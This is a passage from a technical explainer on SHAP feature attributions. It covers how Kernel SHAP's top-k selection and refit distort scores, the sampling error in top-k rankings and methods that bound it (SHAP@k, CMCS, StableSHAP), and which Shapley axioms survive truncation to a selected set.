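No set of scores satisfies all twelve equations. The best weighted fit is 3, 2.5 and 2.5, which are the Shapley values. The best weighted fit equals the Shapley values for any model, as long as the regression includes every mask and every feature.

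To pick k features, the code runs k steps of least-angle regression (LARS), the algorithm behind LIME's lasso path, on these equations. A new feature enters when its correlation with the unexplained remainder matches that of the features already in. A feature can later drop out of a lasso path, but plain LARS keeps every feature that has entered. Plain LARS is the default in scikit-learn's `lars_path` (*sklearn.linear_model.lars_path*), so ten steps normally give exactly ten features. The other regularization settings use different routines. Geada's Red Hat development ticket, *Compare the three regularization choices in original repo*, lists the three as LARS Path, LassoLarsIC and Lasso.

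To find the first feature in the running model, we multiply the right-hand side of every equation containing a given feature by that equation's weight, then add the results. The total is 34 for feature 1 and 31 for each of features 2 and 3. These totals rank the features by correlation because the three columns of the regression have the same length. LARS therefore adds feature 1 first. Each unit of its coefficient lowers its own total by 8 and the other two by 2, so all three totals equal 30 when the coefficient reaches 0.5. With k = 2, LARS must then add either feature 2 or feature 3, and the choice depends on column order or rounding error. We assume it adds feature 2.

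LARS does not always select the features with the largest absolute Shapley values, even when it has every mask. Consider

f = 6·z1 + 4·z2 − 5·z3

Its Shapley values are 6, 4 and −5, so a plot limited to two named features would show features 1 and 3. LARS starts with totals of 46, 34 and −20. It adds feature 1 first, then adds feature 2 when feature 1's coefficient reaches 2, because their totals are then equal in absolute value. Feature 3's total would not have matched feature 1's in absolute value until that coefficient reached 2.6, so LARS selects features 1 and 2 and leaves out the only feature that lowers the output.

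The reason is that the equations ask the scores to account for the total change in the output, which is positive here. With every mask included, a feature's initial total is proportional to

φj + ((d − 2)/d)·Δ

where Δ is the instance's output minus the base value. If Δ is positive, features with positive scores have a head start over those with negative scores, and if Δ is negative the advantage is reversed. The head start shrinks as the selected features account for more of Δ, so it matters most in the first few steps. LARS's choice is not even the better fit here. After the refit described below, the squared errors over the six masks add up to 75 for features 1 and 2, compared with 48 for features 1 and 3.

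### The refit: 4.25 and 3.75

Once it has its k features, the code refits their scores by weighted least squares, as LIME's K-LASSO does. The documentation calls this a "debiased lasso". Unlike LIME's refit, this one uses the Shapley kernel and forces the scores to add up to Δ. The code writes the last selected feature's score as Δ minus the sum of the others, solves for the others, and then computes the last score. A brute-force notebook in SHAP's documentation enforces the sum only approximately, by giving the empty and full masks a weight of 10,000 instead of the infinite weight the kernel assigns them.

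For the running model with features 1 and 2 kept, Δ = 8, so φ2 = 8 − φ1. Only the masks that contain exactly one of the two features help determine φ1:

- With only feature 1 present, the output is 3, so φ1 should be 3.
- With features 1 and 3 present, the output is again 3, so φ1 should be 3.
- With only feature 2 present, the output is 0, so φ2 should be 0 and φ1 should be 8.
- With features 2 and 3 present, the output is 5, so φ2 should be 5 and φ1 should be 3.

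These masks have equal weight, so the best fit is the average, 17/4 = 4.25. That leaves 3.75 for feature 2, and feature 3 gets zero. The methods covered so far therefore give different accounts of the same prediction, even when they keep the same two features:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Shapley values | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Shapley values, cut by a plot | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 in the last row | 8 |
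| Kernel SHAP, `num_features(2)` | 4.25 | 3.75 | 0 | 8 |
| LIME, default width | 3 | 2.87 | Not shown | 5.87 |

The refit splits feature 3's Shapley value of 2.5 equally between features 1 and 2. Whenever the regression includes every mask, the refit divides the sum of the dropped features' Shapley values by k and adds the result to each kept feature's value. In the second model, the dropped score of −5 lowers the other two from 6 and 4 to 3.5 and 1.5. Someone reading that explanation would see two features that moderately raise the output, with no sign of a third that lowers it by 5.

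Nothing in the model justifies an equal split. Feature 1 does not interact with feature 3 in the running model, yet it receives as much of feature 3's score as feature 2 does. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* notes that Lundberg and Lee chose the Shapley kernel so that the regression would return Shapley values, not so that the surrogate would predict well. When the regression leaves out features, the kernel no longer makes it return Shapley values.

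How much the refit changes the remaining scores depends on what was dropped. If a model has 11 features and the dropped one scores 0.02, the refit adds 0.002 to each of the others. If a model has 100 features and the 90 dropped ones score 0.01 each, it adds 0.09 to each of the ten kept features. An experiment in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) uses a cancer model with 100 genes. Under the current default, an explanation of this model would set the scores of at least 90 genes to zero and credit their combined effect to the rest.

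Adding the same amount to every kept score preserves their signed order but can change their order by absolute value. For example, adding 0.02 to scores of 0.10 and −0.11 gives 0.12 and −0.09, which reverses their order in a waterfall plot.

The usual check on SHAP values is that they add up to the difference between the output and the base value. It cannot detect any of this because the refit forces the values to have that sum, but the number of exact zeros is a visible sign. If Kernel SHAP explains a 20-feature model with the default settings, a waterfall plot shows nine features and a row for "11 other features", which combines one nonzero score and ten zeros.

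The library also repeats the selection for each instance and each output of the model. A feature that always ranks eleventh gets a score of zero every time, so it disappears from a beeswarm plot or a table of averages even if it matters a little for every instance. In a model with three classes, the library may keep a feature for one class and drop it for another. The three class probabilities add up to 1, so a feature's full Shapley values over the three classes add up to zero, but its scores after selection may not.

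### Turning selection off, and other implementations

Setting `l1_reg` to `False` or 0 skips the selection and returns scores for all the features. The deprecated `auto` setting also skips it if the sample covers at least 20% of the masks. `num_features(10)` runs the selection regardless of how many masks the sample covers, but removes no features if ten or fewer differ from the background data. A user who wants Shapley values and a short list can turn selection off and limit how many features the plot shows, although the regression on all the features needs enough masks to estimate every score well.

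Not all packages share this default. The manual for version 0.8.0 of `kernelshap`, an R package, lists no argument for a lasso penalty or a number of features. The package fits all the scores under the constraint on their sum. Documentation hosted by ModelOriented describes its results as exact for the chosen background data with up to eight features, and "almost exact" with more. For a model with 11 or more features, `kernelshap` and `shap` can therefore give different scores under their default settings, even if both use the same background data and every mask.

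Captum's *KernelShap*, for PyTorch models, also has no argument for selecting features. It draws only 25 samples by default, so users with many features will probably need to raise that number. The Kernel SHAP class in shapiq, another Python library, also estimates all the Shapley values. shapiq's waterfall plot, adapted from `shap`, has the same default `max_display` of 10, so users get the short list without the refit.

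Two packages stay closer to the old behaviour of `shap`. The GPU version in RAPIDS's cuML library sets `l1_reg` to `auto` by default. Alibi, which runs `shap`'s own `KernelExplainer` internally, offers `auto`, AIC and BIC, and Seldon's *KernelSHAP* lists 0 or `False` as the values that turn selection off.

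## Sampling error in SHAP's top k, and methods that bound it

With its selection step turned off, Kernel SHAP scores every feature, but with more than about a dozen features it usually estimates those scores from a sample of masks. Another sample can rank the features differently, as with LIME. The error is easier to bound than LIME's because a Shapley value is a plain average of marginal contributions, and the statistics of sample averages are well understood.

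### When exact scores are out of reach

An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2^d sets of features. Sarpong and Commey note that each v(S) also takes computation, because the interventional version averages the model's output over the background data. With 20 features and 100 background rows, that comes to about 105 million runs of the model.

For some models, SHAP scores are easy to calculate exactly, without sampling. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if the features are independent, calculating the scores is about as hard as calculating the model's average output. One direction of the proof follows from local accuracy, because subtracting the sum of the scores from the model's output gives the average. For the other direction, they calculate the average output several times with shifted feature probabilities, then solve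 a system of linear equations for the scores. The average is easy to calculate for linear regression and decision trees, so the scores are too. For logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activations, both problems are #P-hard, which means they are at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, a problem for which no fast algorithm is known.

When features depend on one another, the choice of value function also matters. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard the different versions of SHAP are to compute when a finite dataset gives the distribution. For decision trees and for tree ensembles that predict a number, interventional and single-reference scores take polynomial time, while conditional scores are NP-hard. For neural networks and for ensembles that classify by majority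 vote, even single-reference scores are hard to compute.

A top-k set depends only on the order of the scores, but even the order is hard to compute in general. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) studied models that consist of alternative conditions, such as "bankrupt, or late payments and high debt". They showed that, under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide, for every model of this kind, whether one feature's score is smaller than another's. A polynomial-time algorithm that returned the exact top-k set for every k, and recognised ties, could be used to make all these comparisons, so there is probably no such algorithm.

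This is a worst-case result. For a yes/no model, sampling quickly estimates any score to within a fixed error such as 0.01, so the hard cases must be those where two scores are extremely close.

### Two ways to sample

Permutation sampling draws a random order, adds the features one at a time and records what each adds. After M orders, a feature's estimated score is the average of its M contributions. The 95% confidence interval is

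estimate ± 1.96·σ/√M

where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's contributions. In the running model, feature 1 adds 3 in every order, so a single order gives its exact score. Feature 2 adds 5 if it comes after feature 3 and nothing otherwise, so σ is 2.5. After 100 orders its interval is still about ±0.49, almost as large as the 0.5 by which it trails feature 1.

Kernel SHAP draws masks with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel and estimates all the scores in one regression. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee proved that this estimator converges to the Shapley values, but could not prove that it is unbiased at a given sample size. They therefore built a provably unbiased version, but it was much slower, needing about 30 times as many samples as the original for the same accuracy on census data. The original estimator had negligible bias in their experiments, so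 they recommend keeping it.

To get confidence intervals for the original KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee run it on several small batches of m masks, calculate the variance of the estimates across batches, and multiply it by m/n to estimate the variance for the full sample of n masks. This assumes that the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, which they observed but did not prove.

They also proposed paired sampling, in which every mask comes with its complement. In the running model, the mask with only feature 2 has an output of 0, which gives an estimate of 0 for feature 2's score. Its complement, with features 1 and 3, has an output of 3. Since the scores must add up to 8, this gives an estimate of 8 − 3 = 5 for feature 2. The average of the two estimates is 2.5, the exact Shapley value. The errors cancel because feature 3 is absent from one mask and present in the other. They cancel completely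 in any model whose interactions involve at most two features at a time, once the sample includes enough different pairs.

Larger interactions leave some error, but pairing still cut the number of samples by a factor of 2.5 to 14 on four datasets, with an average of about 9. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps Kernel SHAP and that the paired estimates are approximately normal in large samples. For the unbiased version, Covert and Lee could guarantee that pairing helps for every combination of scores only if the model meets an extra condition. These combinations include the difference between two scores, which a top-k set depends on.

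### How many samples a score gap needs

Suppose features i and j are next to each other at the cut-off, and an analyst samples n contributions separately for each. A formula in Goldwasser and Hooker's *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* gives the sample size needed to tell them apart:

n = (Z / gap)² · (σi² + σj²)

Z is 1.96 for a 5% significance level. With this many samples, the two estimates are in the wrong order in 2.5% of runs.

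Adding a small term c·z2 to the running model breaks the tie between features 2 and 3. They then score 2.5 + c and 2.5, so for k = 2 the score gap is c. Each feature's contributions still have a variance of 6.25.

| Score gap | Samples per feature |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 190 |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 |
| 0.01 | about 480,000 |

A model with only three features doesn't require sampling, because all eight masks can be evaluated, but the same numbers apply if these features belong to a model with hundreds of others. Detecting a gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples.

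This may explain a result in *The best way to select features?* (Man and Chan, 2020). Man and Chan ranked features over whole datasets, using random forests and SHAP's permutation explainer. On a synthetic dataset, the most frequent top feature ranked first in only about 80 of 100 runs. On three of four datasets, repeated rankings still disagreed after 1,000 repetitions of the sampling, and they concluded that the selected features do not converge to a unique set. However, near-ties would produce the same disagreement at 1,000 repetitions even if the rankings did eventually converge.

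Covert and Lee suggest stopping Kernel SHAP when the largest standard deviation is below a small share, such as 1%, of the range from the lowest score to the highest. This rule doesn't take into account the gap between scores at the cut-off. In the invented credit example, the scores run from −0.35 to 0.40, so the rule allows a standard deviation of up to 0.0075. That is precise enough to separate debt at 0.20 from account history at 0.15. But if the two scores differed by only 0.005, they could still come out in the wrong order in about a third of runs.

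### SHAP@k

Kariyappa and colleagues designed SHAP@k to draw samples only where they can change the top-k set. They treat the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and wants to find the best k in as few plays as possible. Each feature is a machine, and each sampled contribution is a payout.

Such methods would run forever on exact ties, so they allow approximate answers. Let φ(k) be the k-th highest Shapley value. A set of k features is an (ε, δ) solution if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every feature in it has a Shapley value of at least φ(k) − ε. For the running model with k = 2 and ε = 0.1, features 1 and 2 or features 1 and 3 would be a correct answer.

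The definition can allow a selection that omits the highest-scoring feature. Suppose late payments, debt and account history score 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15. With k = 2 and ε = 0.05, debt and account history qualify. The stopping rules below exclude this outcome if the confidence intervals are right, because no omitted feature can then score more than ε above a selected one. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) adds a second requirement to the definition, that no omitted feature may score above φ(k) + ε.

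SHAP@k gives each of the d features a confidence interval that fails with probability at most δ/d, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. A naive stopping rule then samples until every interval is at most ε wide. The overlap rule that Kariyappa and colleagues propose looks at only two features:

1. Put the k features with the highest estimates in one group and the rest in another.
2. In the top group, find the feature whose interval reaches lowest. Call its lower end α.
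3. In the other group, find the feature whose interval reaches highest. Call its upper end β.
4. Stop if β − α ≤ ε.

Here are invented intervals for the credit example, with k = 2 and ε = 0.01.

| Feature | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Debt | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| Short account history | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.17 |
| Age of car | −0.05 | −0.15 to 0.05 |
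| Savings | −0.35 | −0.45 to −0.25 |

The contested features are debt, with α = 0.18, and account history, with β = 0.17. Since β − α is −0.01, the overlap rule stops. The naive rule would keep sampling until the interval for late payments was 20 times narrower, which takes 400 times as many samples, even though that feature is clearly in the top two.

If the overlap rule does not end the sampling, SHAP@k draws one more estimate for each of the two contested features and checks again. This greedy sampling works only if the method can sample features separately. SamplingSHAP@k uses both the overlap rule and greedy sampling. KernelSHAP@k uses only the overlap rule, because Kernel SHAP estimates all the scores from the same masks.

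Kariyappa and colleagues tested the methods on neural networks trained on four credit datasets. For each rejected applicant, they looked for the four features that counted most against the applicant. They set ε to 0.005 and δ to one in a million. Absent features took their values from a single approved applicant, so each mask needed one run of the model. The table shows the average number of runs per explanation and, for comparison, the number of possible masks.

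| Dataset (features) | All masks | Kernel SHAP, naive | KernelSHAP@k | Sampling SHAP, naive | SamplingSHAP@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (61) | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 221,114 | 27,632 | 397,607 | 27,982 |
| Give Me Some Credit (11) | 2,048 | 6,883 | 5,593 | 10,501 | 3,184 |
| HELOC (23) | 8.4 million | 59,230 | 12,986 | 95,641 | 9,221 |
| UCI Credit Approval (15) | 32,768 | 34,336 | 7,275 | 53,460 | 14,485 |

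The savings range from 1.2 to 14.2 times. The reported fivefold average matches the geometric mean of the eight ratios. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, evaluating every mask would have taken less computation than any of the four methods and given exact scores. The saving is most useful for models with 20 or more features.

SHAP@k ranks features by their signed scores, so a user who wants the largest effects in either direction would have to adapt it. Kolpaczki and colleagues leave the same extension of their own method to future work.

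The guarantee also depends on a normal approximation, which can fail badly for a feature that rarely matters. Suppose a feature adds 10 to the output in 1% of sampled contributions and nothing in the rest, so that its score is 0.1. There is about a 74% chance that 30 samples are all zero. If they are, the estimated standard deviation is also zero, and the method computes a zero-width interval around a score of 0 instead of 0.1. Since greedy sampling returns only to contested features, it may never sample this one again.

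### Testing a ranking, before and after sampling

Goldwasser and Hooker object that SHAP@k accepts approximate answers and that dividing δ among all the features makes its intervals wider than necessary. Their tests check whether the observed top-k set is exactly right. One test compares each selected feature with each omitted one and verifies the set if every comparison is significant. It needs no correction for the number of comparisons, because it calculates each p-value conditional on which feature scored higher. Often the result depends only on the comparison with the closest omitted feature, and the test is then an ordinary comparison of two averages. If debt scores 0.20 and account history 0.15, standard errors of 0.015 each give a Z of 2.36, which is significant at the 5% level, while standard errors of 0.02 give 1.77, which is not.

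Another test also verifies the order. It compares the top feature with all the others, then the runner-up with those below it, and so on until a comparison fails. On a German credit dataset, it failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants at the 5% level. Across five datasets, with 30 instances each and 50 runs per instance, neither test exceeded its permitted error rate for any instance. This held for estimates from both permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP, which is reassuring because the tests assume independent estimates and Kernel SHAP does not provide them.

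These tests suit a finished set of scores, because an analyst who keeps sampling and testing until a result is significant is more likely to get one by chance. SHAP@k has the same problem, since it recalculates its intervals after every new pair of samples but divides δ only among the features, not among the repeated checks.

Goldwasser and Hooker propose two methods that sample until the list is stable. SPRT-SHAP applies a sequential test to Kernel SHAP, which allows a check after any number of samples but requires stronger evidence. In their experiments it made few errors, but on four of the five datasets it could not verify the order of the top five features within its budget. StableSHAP uses permutation sampling. When a comparison between two features fails, it discards their samples and draws a new set, with the size given by the formula above. This makes each test independent of the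 last, although running several tests still raises the chance of an error. In the experiments, its error rate for some instances reached the permitted 10% or 20% but never exceeded it.

For one person in a census dataset, StableSHAP took only the initial 100 samples for the top feature, marital status, because that feature was so far ahead of the others. It used most of the remaining samples on features near the top-k cut-off.

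The same approach works for LIME with lasso selection. Goldwasser and Hooker adapted S-LIME's step-by-step tests by dividing the permitted error rate by k, so that the overall limit applies to the whole list. The error rate was at most 2% on four of the five datasets and reached 8% on the fifth, where the limit was 20%. On two datasets, the method could not verify any top five.

### Comparing features on the same masks

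What matters at the cut-off is the difference between two estimates, and its variance depends on how they move together:

variance of the difference = σi² + σj² − 2·covariance

Kolpaczki and colleagues use the last term. If both estimates tend to be too high or too low in the same sample, their errors partly cancel in the difference. This helps to rank the two scores, though it doesn't make either one more accurate.

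Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS) draws one random set S of features per round. For every feature, it measures the difference in output between S with the feature and S without it. A round takes d + 1 evaluations of v, one for S itself and one for each feature. To keep the estimates unbiased, CMCS first draws the size of S, with every size from 0 to d equally likely, and then draws that many features.

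For example, in the running model, whichever of features 2 and 3 comes later in a random order gets the whole 5, so their estimates move in opposite directions. In CMCS, feature 2 gets 5 if S contains feature 3, and feature 3 gets 5 if S contains feature 2. A large S often contains both features and a small S often contains neither, so their estimates tend to move together.

| How the two features are sampled | Variance of the difference | Samples for a gap of 0.1 |
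|---|---|---|
| Separately | 12.5 | about 4,800 |
| In the same random order | 25 | about 9,600 |
| With the same random set (CMCS) | 8.3 | about 3,200 |

In a model with many features, CMCS would need about a third as many evaluations of v as either of the other methods to separate this pair.

In their experiments, CMCS and permutation sampling estimated the full set of scores about equally well, but CMCS was clearly better at finding the top k. An extension called CMCS@K uses the two contested features and the stopping rule from SHAP@k. It needed an average of 16,437 evaluations to find the top five features of a 20-feature credit model with ε = 0.0005 and δ = 0.01, compared with 21,939 for SHAP@k. The scores in that test divided up the model's accuracy on a whole dataset, not a single prediction.

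The three tests on single predictions each had only 14 features, which gives 16,384 possible masks. CMCS@K used 14,406 evaluations for a census model and 108,267 for an image classifier, so an exact calculation for the image classifier would have taken less than a sixth as many evaluations. Small models make good test cases because the true top five is known, but nobody needs these methods for models that small.

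When the methods ran on a fixed budget rather than until they met a guarantee, ordinary Kernel SHAP did about as well as the best CMCS variants for k = 3. Kolpaczki and colleagues left it out of the comparison with guarantees, saying that it gives no confidence bounds, although KernelSHAP@k uses the intervals that Covert and Lee developed.

Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in *ShaplEIG*, address cases where evaluating a single v(S) takes a lot of computation, for example because it requires retraining a model. They fit a statistical model to the values of v measured so far and choose the next set by how much information its value should give about the Shapley values. This improved accuracy when only a few evaluations were feasible. The method is meant to estimate all the scores accurately, so it may use evaluations on features far from the cut-off.

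### The background data as a second sample

All these intervals treat v as exact. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which passages of text to keep in a language model's input, distinguishes the error caused by sampling orders from the error in v itself. If every v(S) is wrong by at most ε, each marginal contribution can be wrong by up to 2ε, and so can each score. Sampling more orders does not reduce this error. The difference between two scores is an average of terms v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}), so it can also be wrong by at most 2ε. Errors in v therefore cannot change the top-k set if the score gap is larger than 2ε.

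In SHAP, v is usually wrong in this sense because the background data are a sample. An interventional score is meant to describe an average over a population, but the software averages over perhaps 100 rows. Shapley values are additive, so a feature's score is the average of the scores it would get with each row as the single reference. If B is the number of rows and τ is the standard deviation of those single-reference scores, the score's standard error from the choice of rows is τ/√B.

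When each feature is independently present in half the background population, the running model's top two features are 2 and 3, with 1.875 each against 1.5 for feature 1, as calculated earlier. The table gives a normal approximation of how often a random sample of rows puts feature 1 in the top two.

| Background rows | Feature 1 enters the top two |
|---|---|
| 20 | 44% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 500 | 0.1% |

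These errors occur even if the software evaluates all eight masks for every row. The mask sampling error is then zero, so an interval based on it has zero width. This width is correct for these 100 rows, because their scores are exact, but it does not account for the different list that another 100 rows could produce. Tree SHAP has the same limitation when it calculates exact interventional scores from a background sample.

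Drawing a new background row with every random order lets one interval cover the error from both the row and the order. In this example, feature 2's sampled contributions have a variance of 5.86, of which 4.30 comes from the choice of row and 1.56 from the order. An interval that counted only the order would be about half as wide as it should be. Covert and Lee similarly pair each sampled mask with one random row when they estimate scores that describe a whole dataset. This converged much faster than averaging over the rows for every mask.

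If the software has scored the instance against each row separately, the spread of those scores gives τ directly. The analyst can then apply the usual formula for a standard error, or resample the rows and count how often the top-k set changes. Adding rows reduces the error, but with Kernel SHAP it also requires more runs of the model. With 20 features and the `shap` library's default of 2,088 masks, 100 rows take about 209,000 runs and 1,000 rows about 2.1 million.

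There is no background error if the analyst wants a comparison with one particular reference, as in the credit experiments by Kariyappa and colleagues. Their intervals account for all the sampling error in comparisons with the approved applicant they chose. Comparing the same rejected applicant with a different approved one could still produce four different reasons, and each list would have its own one-in-a-million bound on the chance of error.

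## Which SHAP axioms hold for the selected set

Exact Shapley values have no sampling error, so the k largest form the true top-k set, but that set lacks most of the properties that make the scores attractive. Lundberg and Lee proved their theorem for a complete set of scores. A top-k list depends entirely on comparisons between features, and symmetry is the only axiom that compares two features of the same model. The others concern the total, a single feature, or the same feature in different models. *Feature Importance* (2023) observes that users informally take a larger Shapley value to mean a more important variable, although it is unclear what a value of 7.2 means on its own.

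The tests below rank features by absolute score unless they mention signed scores.

### Local accuracy

For the running model with k = 2, the top features are feature 1, which scores 3, and either feature 2 or feature 3, which score 2.5 each. The two selected scores add up to 5.5, but the model's output is 8, so local accuracy fails. A program can restore the total only by reporting the remaining 2.5, as a waterfall plot does in its last row, or by changing the selected scores, as Kernel SHAP's refit does when it returns 4.25 and 3.75.

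When features are ranked by absolute score, no omitted score is larger in absolute value than the k-th, so the omitted scores add up to at most d − k times the k-th score's absolute value. Their sum can also be negative. For example, the model 6·z1 + 4·z2 − 5·z3 has an output of 5 when every input is 1. Ranking by signed score selects 6 and 4, which add up to 10 and leave a remainder of −5.

### Symmetry, ties and a variable k

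Features 2 and 3 of the running model are interchangeable, but a two-feature list that includes feature 1 can include only one of them. The only two-feature list that treats them equally contains both and leaves out feature 1, which has the highest score.

Random tie-breaking gives features 2 and 3 the same chance of appearing, but each user still sees only one of them. Kernel SHAP's refit increases the difference between them by assigning 3.75 to the feature it keeps and zero to the other.

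A program could instead return every feature whose score is at least the k-th highest. For k = 2 it would list all three features, and symmetry would hold. But for a product of 100 independent features that each average zero, all the features tie, so the program would list all 100. Exact ties are also rare in computed scores, so in practice the program would need a tolerance, which would be as arbitrary as k. In the first run of the invented credit example, debt scored 0.20 and account history 0.15. With k = 3, a tolerance of 0.06 would admit account history and one of 0.04 would not.

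Another option is to let k vary and cut the list at the largest gap between consecutive scores. This never separates tied features unless all the scores are equal. It would return feature 1 alone for the running model, and late payments and savings for the credit example. The user can no longer choose the length of the list, which may be acceptable for an analyst but awkward for a form with four blank lines.

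### Null features

A null feature has a Shapley value of zero. If at least k features have nonzero scores, they all rank above it, so it stays out of the top k. If fewer than k features have nonzero scores, a list of exactly k features has to include some that score zero. The same applies to features that missingness sets to zero, so a ten-word list for a four-word email would include at least six words that are not in the email.

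The condition concerns nonzero scores, and having k features that affect the output is not enough. Consider

f = 3·z1 + 5·z2·z3 − 2.5·z2

The model's Shapley values are 3, 0 and 2.5. Feature 2 has a value of 0 because it lowers the output by 2.5 on its own and raises it by 2.5 when feature 3 is present, and the two effects cancel in the average. If the model also had an unused fourth feature, that feature would tie with feature 2 at 0, and the top three could include it instead of feature 2.

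Signed ranking needs the stronger condition that at least k features have positive scores, because a score of zero ranks above every negative score. Suppose the applicant in the credit example also has a feature that the model doesn't use, such as a customer number. The signed scores are then 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0, −0.05 and −0.35, and a list of four reasons for refusal would include the customer number. A lender can avoid this by stopping at the last positive score, even if the list is then shorter than planned.

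With the conditional value function, the guarantee covers only features that are null in v, and a feature the model ignores may not be null in v. In the earlier example with a copied feature, the unused copy had a score of 0.25 and pushed a used feature out of the top two. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) similarly argues that Shapley values in general can give irrelevant variables nonzero importance, which undermines feature selection.

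Kernel SHAP's own selection step also keeps null features out if at least k Shapley values are nonzero and the regression includes every mask. This needs a proof, because LARS does not always pick the features with the largest scores. Let R be the part of the output change that the selected features have not yet accounted for. An unselected feature's correlation with the remainder is proportional to

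φj + ((d − 2)/d)·R

For a null feature, only the second term is left. Suppose R is positive when a null feature is about to enter. Every feature with a positive score must already be selected, because its correlation would have been higher. By then the selected features' coefficients have reached or passed their Shapley values, and the unselected features' scores are zero or negative, so R cannot be positive. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out a negative R. So R is zero, and every unselected feature has a score of zero.

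*Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds that a weighted regression like LIME's can give null features nonzero scores, depending on the weights. For example, suppose f = 5·z2·z3, so that feature 1 is null, and the full mask has three times the weight of each of the other seven masks. The best fit then gives features 2 and 3 a score of 2.81 each and feature 1 a score of 0.31. For tabular data, LIME varies the features independently, so the score of a null feature tends to zero, but its masks for text lack this independence.

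### Consistency

Now change the running model to

f = 3.2·z1 + 7·z2·z3

Feature 1 used to add 3 in every case and now adds 3.2, so its score rises from 3 to 3.2, which satisfies consistency. But features 2 and 3 each rise from 2.5 to 3.5, so feature 1 falls from first place to third and out of the top two. Consistency doesn't prevent this because it only compares a feature's score with its own earlier score, and a feature's rank also depends on the other features' scores.

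LIME at its default width has the same reversal, because its scores for features 2 and 3 rise from 2.87 to 4.01. With Kernel SHAP's selection, even the score violates consistency. LARS now picks features 2 and 3, so feature 1's reported score drops from 4.25 to zero although all its contributions increased.

A weaker property holds for signed ranking. If the contributions of a selected feature i rise or stay the same and no other feature's contributions rise, then i stays selected, because its score does not fall and no other score rises. For example, adding the term 0.2·z1 to the model meets this condition for feature 1.

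Ranking by absolute value fails even this test. In 6·z1 + 4·z2 − 5·z3, the top two are features 1 and 3. Changing the −5 to −3 raises feature 3's contribution in every case and does not change the others. Its score rises from −5 to −3, but feature 2 replaces it in the top two. This is sensible for a list of the largest effects, but it might surprise someone who has read that SHAP is "consistent".

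### Additivity and ensembles

As with LIME's scores, a feature can rank first in the sum of two models without ranking first in either one. Suppose a forest averages two trees, 5·z1 + 4·z2 and 4·z2 + 5·z3. Their scores, (5, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 5), add up to (5, 8, 5), so feature 2 ranks first in the forest. An analyst who counted votes for each tree's top feature would miss it.

Collecting each tree's full ranking would not help either. If the 4 in both trees is replaced with a 1, each tree ranks its features as before, but the sums become 5, 2 and 5, and feature 2 comes last. Any method that uses only the rankings must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The analyst has to average all the scores before cutting the list. This also works for boosted trees, whose outputs add up, but not for an ensemble that classifies by majority vote, because its output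 is not a sum of the trees' outputs.

If features are ranked by absolute score, one that scores 5 in one tree and −5 in the other can top both lists, even though its scores cancel to zero in the forest. With signed ranking, any k features that form a top-k set of both trees also form a top-k set of the forest. Each of them scores at least as much as any feature outside the set in both trees, and adding the inequalities shows that the same holds in the forest.

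With feature selection, Kernel SHAP's scores themselves are no longer additive. When k = 1, the refit gives the full 9 to feature 1 in the first tree and to feature 3 in the second. In the sum of the trees, it gives 18 to feature 2, which scored zero in both trees.

*Feature Importance* questions whether importance should be additive, since one might expect it not to be when features interact. Additive scores are still useful to an analyst with an ensemble, because they make it possible to explain the ensemble from its component models.

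### Published axioms for selections and rankings

Sarpong and Commey cite work by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who showed with counterexamples that the classical Shapley axioms do not guarantee good results when people use the scores to choose a subset of features. Axioms written for sets do exist, although they are much weaker than the ones for scores. *Explaining by Removing* gives three, for methods that search directly for an optimal set:

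- Symmetry: if an optimal set contains feature i but not j, and the two have the same marginal contributions, replacing i with j gives another optimal set.
- Dummy: for every null feature, some optimal set leaves it out.
- Marginalism: two value functions with the same marginal contributions have the same optimal sets.

If we count every valid top-k set as optimal, choosing the k features with the largest Shapley values always satisfies symmetry and marginalism, and it satisfies the dummy property when at least k scores are nonzero. This version of symmetry is easier to meet than the one tested above. For example, choosing features 1 and 2 satisfies it if features 1 and 3 would have been equally good.

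*Explaining by Removing* states that all the selection methods it covers have these properties, including two that look for the k features with the highest joint value v(S). But a fixed k can break the dummy property. For f = 5·z1 − 3·z2 with an unused (null) third feature and k = 2, the pair {1, 3} has a value of 5, {1, 2} has 2 and {2, 3} has −3. The only optimal pair contains the null feature, because adding it to feature 1 leaves the value at 5, while adding feature 2 lowers it. Signed ranking can list a null feature for the same reason.

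The paper found no counterpart to efficiency or additivity, and it notes that more than one method satisfies the three properties. Leave-one-out scores, which put features 2 and 3 in the running model's top two, also satisfy them under the same condition on nonzero scores.

Research on social ranking comes closer to what a top-k list needs. It ranks individuals by looking at how the groups they belong to rank. *Desirability and social rankings* (2024) calls player i strictly more desirable than j if replacing j with i raises the value of some groups and leaves the rest unchanged. The Shapley value respects this, because the difference between two scores is an average, with positive weights, of exactly such replacements. For features 1 and 2 of the running model,

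φ1 − φ2 = ½·[v({1}) − v({2})] + ½·[v({1, 3}) − v({2, 3})] = ½·3 + ½·(−2) = 0.5

If every bracket is zero or positive and at least one is positive, feature i must score higher than feature j. Selecting the top k features by signed score therefore never keeps a feature while dropping a strictly more desirable one. Selecting by absolute score can do so, because a score of −5 ranks above a score of 1.

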